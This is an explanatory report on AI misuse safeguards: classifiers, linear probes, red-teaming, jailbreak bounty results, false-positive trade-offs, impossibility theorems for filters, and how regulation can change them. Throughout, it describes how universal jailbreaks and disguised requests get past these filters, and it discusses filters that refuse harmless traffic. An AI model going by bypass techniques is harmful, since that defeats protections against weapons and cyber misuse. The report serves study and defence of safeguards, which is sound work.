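# Whether AI misuse safeguards hold up against more capable models and political change

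## What AI safeguards are and how they are tested

AI misuse safeguards are the measures developers take to stop people from using AI models to cause harm. They include technical measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and written rules, such as the terms a customer accepts when opening an account. Developers put the heaviest safeguards on their most capable models because those models could help an attacker most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's Claude Fable 5 model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that no other source offers.

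This report asks whether such measures keep working as models grow more capable, and how easily a change of political priorities or regulation can weaken, tighten or remove them. A safeguard can fail because someone gets past it or because someone with authority over it changes it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to set out everything a developer would have to show before claiming that its safeguards keep risk low. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. Their argument needs two separate claims. The first is that risk stays below a chosen threshold if the safeguards stay in place. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model. They describe at length how to support the first claim.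 For the second, they rely on the developer's own commitments and the assumption that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

That assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers reported a way around some of its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for all users, then brought it back on July 1 with a stricter filter.

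### The layers a request meets

The first safeguards are access controls, which determine who can use the model and which version they get. A developer may check identities so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account. It may also run a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence, had fewer.

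The request then goes to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that estimates whether the request is harmful and blocks it if the estimate passes a set threshold. Products respond to blocked requests differently. With Fable 5, a fallback model that is less capable in the sensitive field answers instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that classifiers that read text use computing power and slow the reply down. Linear probes are appealing for this reason. They are classifiers that use very little computing power and read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) instead of the text.

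If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which has had safety training. During development, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to teach it to decline harmful requests. Safety training is the oldest layer, and no major developer now relies on it alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes it as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and describes separate classifiers as standard for frontier (most advanced) models.

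A second classifier checks the answer. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, it reads the question and answer together, which helps it catch dangerous answers to questions that look innocent on their own.

The last layer operates after the conversation ends. The developer searches stored activity for patterns of misuse and can warn the user, suspend their account, ban them or, in egregious cases, have a person review the record and report it to the authorities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that monitoring mostly detects harm and does little to reduce it directly, so its value depends on whether an alert promptly leads to human review or restricted access. Developers also use what they learn from monitoring to repair the earlier layers. Clymer and colleagues imagine a company that pays for reports of new weaknesses and retrains its model and classifiers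 every 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 ahead of the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, lists a similar set of safeguards, made up of trained refusals, classifiers, later detection and the disruption of threats. This approach is commonly called defence in depth and is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The picture overstates the protection a little, because the layers work best when they have different weaknesses, and a disguise that fools the classifier on the request may well fool the one on the answer too. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this happens in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

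All of these layers also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

### The written layers

The most direct guide to what the classifiers should block is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what its model may be used for. The policy can't prevent misuse by itself, so the developer has to turn it into a technical specification. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives an example: a policy sentence that forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. Safeguards that stop a curious amateur may not stop a well-funded criminal group, and the institute recommends that the requirement also name the kind of attacker the developer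 has in mind.

The frontier safety framework sits above the usage policy. It is a published plan in which a developer links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require, so that test results are supposed to trigger stricter safeguards when needed. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections in response.

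Government rules form the outermost layer, and they vary widely in how binding they are. The export controls of June 2026 bound Anthropic immediately, but the White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalised the framework in August without publishing it.

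A change to any of the written layers can lead to changes in the technical ones, even if nobody finds a vulnerability in them. If a company narrows its list of forbidden uses, its engineers can retrain the classifier to match, and the classifier will then allow requests it used to block.

### False positives and the base rate

Two numbers describe how a classifier performs on ordinary traffic. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Even with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate, most of the people the classifier stops can have done nothing wrong if the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is low enough.

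Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would block 95 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

The developer can move the threshold, but it then trades one error for the other. These figures are invented as well:

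| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Starting point | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 |
| Stricter | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 |

Moving from the looser setting to the starting point catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 270 for each extra harmful request caught. Moving to the next stricter setting catches only four more and blocks another 45,000, or over 11,000 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four requests could do. A developer might accept it to block a recipe for a pandemic agent, but surely not to block help with petty fraud.

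The base rate matters as much as the threshold. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the original classifier would block 9,500 of them and still only about 5,000 harmless requests, so nearly two thirds of its blocks would be correct.

In June 2026, Anthropic added a stricter filter to Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 had already launched with a wide safety margin, meaning that Anthropic deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In biology, the margin covered almost all requests.

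In August, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier by rewriting the rules it learns from and retraining it, rather than only changing its threshold. Retraining can reduce false alarms without necessarily missing more harmful requests, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. Anthropic reports that biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. It also says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, though "generally" does not specify how often.

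### Jailbreaks, red teams and expert hours

A detection rate is a poor measure of how well a safeguard stops determined attackers, because they keep trying after the first refusal. Suppose each attempt against the invented classifier, with its 95% detection rate, had an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who made fourteen attempts would then have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and users who are blocked repeatedly may lose their accounts, but the example shows why testers want to measure how much effort an attack takes.

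Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a category, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a version the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

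The search for jailbreaks is called red-teaming, and developers, hired specialists and governments all do it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's job as independently testing leading AI systems, before and after release, to find weaknesses that developers can then fix. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that has since been renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. "We try really hard to get the answers out," says Xander Davies, who leads the British team, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article describes the team getting a model to comply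 with a dangerous request it had first refused, partly by using automated tools.

Red teams usually report how many hours of expert work, or how much money, it took to find the first universal jailbreak. The case for counting time comes from a simple model of the attacker, which Clymer and colleagues set out in full. Let Q be the number of dangerous questions an attacker would put to an unprotected model each day. Getting r answers then takes r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r answers. If P₀(t) is the attacker's chance of success after t days with the unprotected model, and P₁(t) the chance with the protected one, then

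P₁(r/Q + E(r)) = P₀(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, so the safeguards reduce harm to the extent that people give up in the meantime. To estimate risk, the developer averages P₁ over how long attackers are likely to persist, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts and by the damage a successful attempt would do.

The equation also shows why testers should measure how long it takes to find the first *universal* jailbreak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 30 answers and can get one a day. If each answer requires two more days of work to get past the safeguards, the project takes 90 days instead of 30. If one day's work yields a universal jailbreak, the safeguards cause almost no further delay, and the project takes 31 days.

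Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 who must work for at least two weeks. The model is less suited to dangers where a few answers could do serious damage, because delaying each answer helps much less in those cases.

Measured this way, some safeguards have improved. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests. However, this is a single comparison in one of the most heavily defended fields, and an answer that breaks the rules may still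 be wrong or useless to a novice. Hours from different tests are also hard to compare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that figure concerns cyberattacks, a different model and quite possibly different testers.

When a red team finds no jailbreak, the strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how many hours, with what access and with what reward for success. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and in the same post that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. There is reason for caution about such results, since by the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

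A good test result also becomes less reliable over time. Once a model is public, far more people look for ways around its safeguards, and one of them may publish what they find. The developer also keeps changing the safeguards, so people may be using a version that no one has tested. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify the final fix. For these reasons, Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue for as long as the model is available. When the estimated risk nears the threshold, they would give the developer one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. They checked this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left time to act. They expect a month to be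 too slow for an attack that needs only days, and they do not offer a solution for that case.

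## The case that classifiers can keep pace with stronger models

A month can be too long to leave a weakness open. Developers who build classifiers expect to fix one faster, because engineers can retrain the smaller classifier without changing the model it guards. They also expect classifiers to improve as models become more capable. A capable model can write training examples for a classifier, and engineers can turn a copy of such a model into the classifier itself. A linear probe can also read the guarded model's activations with almost no extra computation.

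Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in roughly this way in June 2026, using a stricter filter. Most of the published evidence also comes from Anthropic, and nearly all the figures are developers' measurements of their own systems.

### Learning from a written list

The approach dates to January 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter that Anthropic has since replaced while keeping its basic method. Engineers first write a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should permit and block. A constitution for chemical weapons might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Listing permitted content is essential for limiting false positives because it shows the classifier where the boundary lies.

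Next, the engineers use a model without safety training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They multiply these examples by translating, paraphrasing and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add new attacks generated by a model and harmless requests supplied by contractors to the training set.

The engineers use this material to train two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. After each token (a word or fragment of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. As soon as the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked, but the system can't take back words already on the screen. In the later stages of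 training, the classifier's score at any point is therefore the highest score so far, so a lower estimate further on can't cancel an alarm.

Developers can adapt the filter to a new danger by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining, without having to collect real cases of misuse by hand.

### Thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to break it. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, it invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and so describe the effort as "over 3,000" hours. They calibrated the estimate using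 the hours participants reported and warn that it may be too high.

An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's typical answer on a checklist of harmful details. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. One report seemed at first to have succeeded on all ten, but it had benefited from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept delivering text briefly after the classifier triggered.

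Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' attempts to see which layer of safeguards blocked them. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards. This figure was probably low because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the meaning changed. Safety training cut the success rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

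However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then trained a version that needed less computing power, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model with safety training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

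The filter that withstood 4,720 hours of human attacks refused nearly half of all traffic. The 0.38-point figure comes from a different, usable filter, which Anthropic had tested mainly with automated attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons requests. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000.

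Anthropic gave two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the vulnerability. So the challenge didn't test how quickly Anthropic could respond to a jailbreak. A quick fix also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak, and a person trying to build a weapon is unlikely to report it.

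The idea that classifiers benefit from better models has better support. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. More training data also helped. A developer whose models are improving can expect its classifiers to improve too if it is willing to devote enough computing power to them, but an extra 23.7% was already a lot.

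### Reading the answer with its question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that overhead and fix a weakness found in further testing. The weakness was that the 2025 design judged requests and answers separately, and either can look harmless without the other. The researchers replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the model writes. This let fewer serious jailbreaks through but took 50% more computation to run, so they then built two systems on the same principle that needed less.

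The table gives their results for all four. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
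| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The discovery rates rest on very few finds, so their apparently steady improvement could partly reflect chance. If the final system were as weak as the 2025 design, testers would have expected three or four finds in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have made one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage system without a probe, they would have made one or none about half the time. The final system is probably no weaker than the 2025 design. The evidence for the fall in cost is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a handful of finds.

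### What two stages cost

A two-stage filter sends every exchange through a cheap check and passes only the suspicious ones to a costly check, which decides whether to refuse. Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the costly one, and e the escalation rate, meaning the share of exchanges that go on to the costly check. The expected cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

In the system without a probe, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the costly one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the costly check. If c₂ is 1, then

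C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

That is less than half the compute needed to run the more compute-intensive classifier on everything. The lightweight check accounts for about 77% of the total, so escalating even less often would save little. With no escalation, the total would still be 0.33. To save more, the engineers had to reduce the compute used by the lightweight check.

A linear probe costs so little that c₁ is close to zero. With a probe as the cheap check, 5.5% of traffic went on to the costly one, which gives

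C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

This is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the eightfold reduction in computing that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of it comes from newer and better-optimised classifiers, which would have needed less computing in any arrangement. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing Claude Opus 4 needs.

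The error rates of the two checks also combine, because the system refuses a request only if both checks flag it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check, which uses little compute, flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and that the second, which uses more, refuses 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The system would then stop about 94% of harmful requests and only 0.05% of harmless ones. The first check can flag so many harmless requests because the second lets nearly all of them through. But a harmful request that gets past the first check never reaches the second, so an attacker may need to fool only the weaker of the two.

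### How a linear probe works

A great deal therefore depends on the probe. As the guarded model processes each token, it computes a long list of activations in each of its layers and would normally discard them afterwards. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b, and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, a probe only works on the model whose activations it was trained on, so each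 new model needs its own probe.

Training a probe takes some care, because the labels describe whole conversations but the probe has to score them while they are still going on. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that question a 50% probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not trigger a block. Second, they weighted each position in the text during training in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A position scoring +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. As a result, the harmless opening barely affects the training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty.

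Researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger, but it also flagged more legitimate scientific questions. Averaging its score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers. The Swiss cheese model assumes this kind of independence between safeguards, and this test measured it.

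Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than what it computes internally. The 7,000 exchanges can't show whether this is true, because nobody adjusted them in response to the probe.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

People who could adjust their attacks did test the complete system, including its probe. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak, defined in this test as a single attack that gets all eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

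Clymer and colleagues' definition is harder for an attacker to meet, since a jailbreak has to work on any question without losing any detail. In that respect, finding no jailbreak that meets the easier standard is a stronger result than finding none that meets theirs. But an attack that works on seven questions out of eight would not count as universal under either definition, and it might still be very useful to someone building a weapon. After 30 hours, the testers did find one attack that worked on more than five questions.

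The results also depend on who was searching. For the two-stage system without a probe, participants in the reward programme had found no jailbreak that matched an unguarded model on every question, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Also, 1,736 hours is less than half the effort participants put into the 2025 public challenge in one week.

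The refusal figure also needs careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a filter records its verdicts without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but it is comparing that rate with the 0.38-point rise of 2025, which rested on those 19 or so conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the 2025 design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop a little under a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system without a probe both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

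### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Anthropic's tests all concerned weapons of mass destruction. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because requests for help with an attack look much like requests for help with defence, and somewhat like ordinary programming requests. Google DeepMind studied them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and that work helped it put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

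Its researchers found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on very long ones. One existing design missed 88% of harmful requests inside prompts close to the maximum length Gemini accepts. A new design, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but training then cost 22 times as much.

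The researchers then built a two-stage filter in which the probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and refers the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier. The combination had a lower error score than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve computer programs, found a probe about as good as the best one the researchers had designed by hand. This is a small piece of direct evidence that better models can help build better filters, but the researchers also got some early results using AlphaEvolve to improve attacks.

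The researchers' error score gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. This is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it means a filter can score well while missing many attacks. The probe they selected had an overall error of 2.6%, yet it missed 42% of the harmful requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 21% of these and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%, so a stronger model does not automatically make a better filter. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt, and they cite work suggesting that this may be impossible to fix.

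### Classifiers that read the rules

Conventional classifiers infer the rules from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so they, like probes, need retraining whenever the rules change. The alternative is to give the classifier the rules along with the text it has to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

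OpenAI developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it says it uses to manage launches. The company often starts a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. Changing a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. But the method takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses two stages as well. A small, fast classifier picks out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines it.

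A model that reads the rules can still misapply them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that gave a model several policies with each case and required the right verdict under every one. The two public models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. A model can score this low even if it judges most individual policies correctly. If a case came with ten policies and a model had an independent 93% chance of judging each correctly, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the training may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

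Editable rules also make test results less reliable, because red-teamers test a classifier with a particular policy, and nobody may have attacked it with the edited one. Retraining at least gives engineers a natural moment to repeat their tests. A policy that is only a page of text can be changed in an afternoon, which lets developers close gaps quickly but also lets a manager under pressure introduce them.

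### What developers run in 2026

Since those tests, developers have had to protect much stronger models. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

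That limit is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate in the December trial. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Even so, the trial's low rate was for a weaker model and a narrower list of dangers.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, Opus 5's safeguards against cyber misuse have the same two-stage design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a trained language model reviews the conversations the probe flags. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. He attributes this largely to Opus 5 being smaller and not trained for cyber tasks, an approach he expects to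 stop working before long. Anthropic explicitly links strictness to capability for Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and has safeguards similar to those of older models.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the best test so far of whether classifiers are keeping pace, because it is stronger than Fable 5 and has the same kind of protection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyber tasks. It also updated the classifiers so that they block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. The classifiers may also have more harmful responses to catch, since in tests Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models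 had. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the card dates from September 1, before the public had much chance to look for one.

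## The case that safeguards only delay misuse

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Some security researchers start from the same premise and conclude that safeguards are useful at most until attackers catch up.

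Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, argues in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, a 2026 essay on his blog, that there is "no foolproof way" to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks, and that banning any one model can only delay the problem. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the IBM engineer Jeff Crume calls the effort "a losing battle". His colleague Sophie Cunningham, who studies criminal activity on the dark web, compares it to whack-a-mole, because nobody can write a standard for everything an attacker might think of.

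The question became political when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after hearing of a single bypass. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which draws on reporting by Axios, asked whether officials would now insist on models that nobody can hack. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Axios listed jailbreak-proof models as one way to end the dispute, but added that perfect resistance may be impossible. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter against the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signers opposed the controls but didn't necessarily consider safeguards futile.

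### One success is enough

A defender has to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. Someone who automates the requests could make 1,000 attempts very quickly, so even a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts may not hold for long.

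The developer can respond by closing accounts that keep triggering its classifiers. Suppose it closes each account after ten failed attempts. One account then gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success. Making 1,000 attempts takes 100 accounts, which are hard to get if the developer checks identities.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that one attacker in 100 knows a method that works 10% of the time, and the other 99 know none that works. The average attempt still succeeds 0.1% of the time. But after 1,000 attempts each, only about 1% of the attackers have succeeded, because the rest keep repeating methods that fail.

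This is reassuring only while the method stays secret. If someone publishes it, every attacker has a 10% chance per attempt, and at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. Closing accounts after ten failures would then achieve very little. The developer has to find and block the method before it spreads. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another company's before long.

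A patch can block a family of jailbreaks if engineers train the classifier on many variations of the method. Anthropic's published figure for the filter it added to Fable 5 in June covers only the reported technique. To learn of new jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

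The 0.1% rate in the example is also far higher than the rate in Anthropic's best published test, which was one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one success, and it would take roughly 137,000 attempts to reach an even chance. But the rate could jump if someone published a working method.

People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restrictions almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that this wasn't a real jailbreak. By the end of June, Anthropic held that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor, unlocking requests in the safety margin, or at most ambiguous ones, and never the core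 dangerous abilities. If so, attackers had gained very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak.

### What a cheap filter can miss

A filter has to use much less compute than the model it guards, so it seems that a powerful model will understand some requests that its filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalized this intuition as a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

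Their main result concerns filters that read only the prompt, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The people who build the filter can send the model test prompts but can't use its internal workings.
- The filter lets nearly all harmless prompts through, and those prompts are varied. This rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything.
- Some puzzles are quick to set but take a known minimum time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers commonly assume this, but nobody has proved it.

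Under these assumptions, for some models an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the speed gap by giving the filter t^ε steps when the model takes t steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is 5/6 and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter gets ten billion, or 1% as many.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read the answer as well as the prompt. The limit holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but they assume that the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A chemist can usually recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, so this second result probably matters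 less for the dangers that developers guard against most heavily.

The theorems also establish only that such models *exist*. Ball and colleagues designed one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial have foreshadowed real attacks before. In 2016, a thief took over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a fair warning, but the theorems give no estimate of how many undetectable prompts an ordinary model would obey, or how long an attacker would need to find one. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the argument as showing that such systems can never be completely safe. Even so, a hole is much less dangerous if it takes years to find rather than ten minutes.

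The second assumption also leaves out linear probes, which use what the guarded model has already worked out about the request. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe purely from the outside, which, if anything, supports using probes. But no theorem guarantees that a probe will work, and Google's probes missed many disguised requests.

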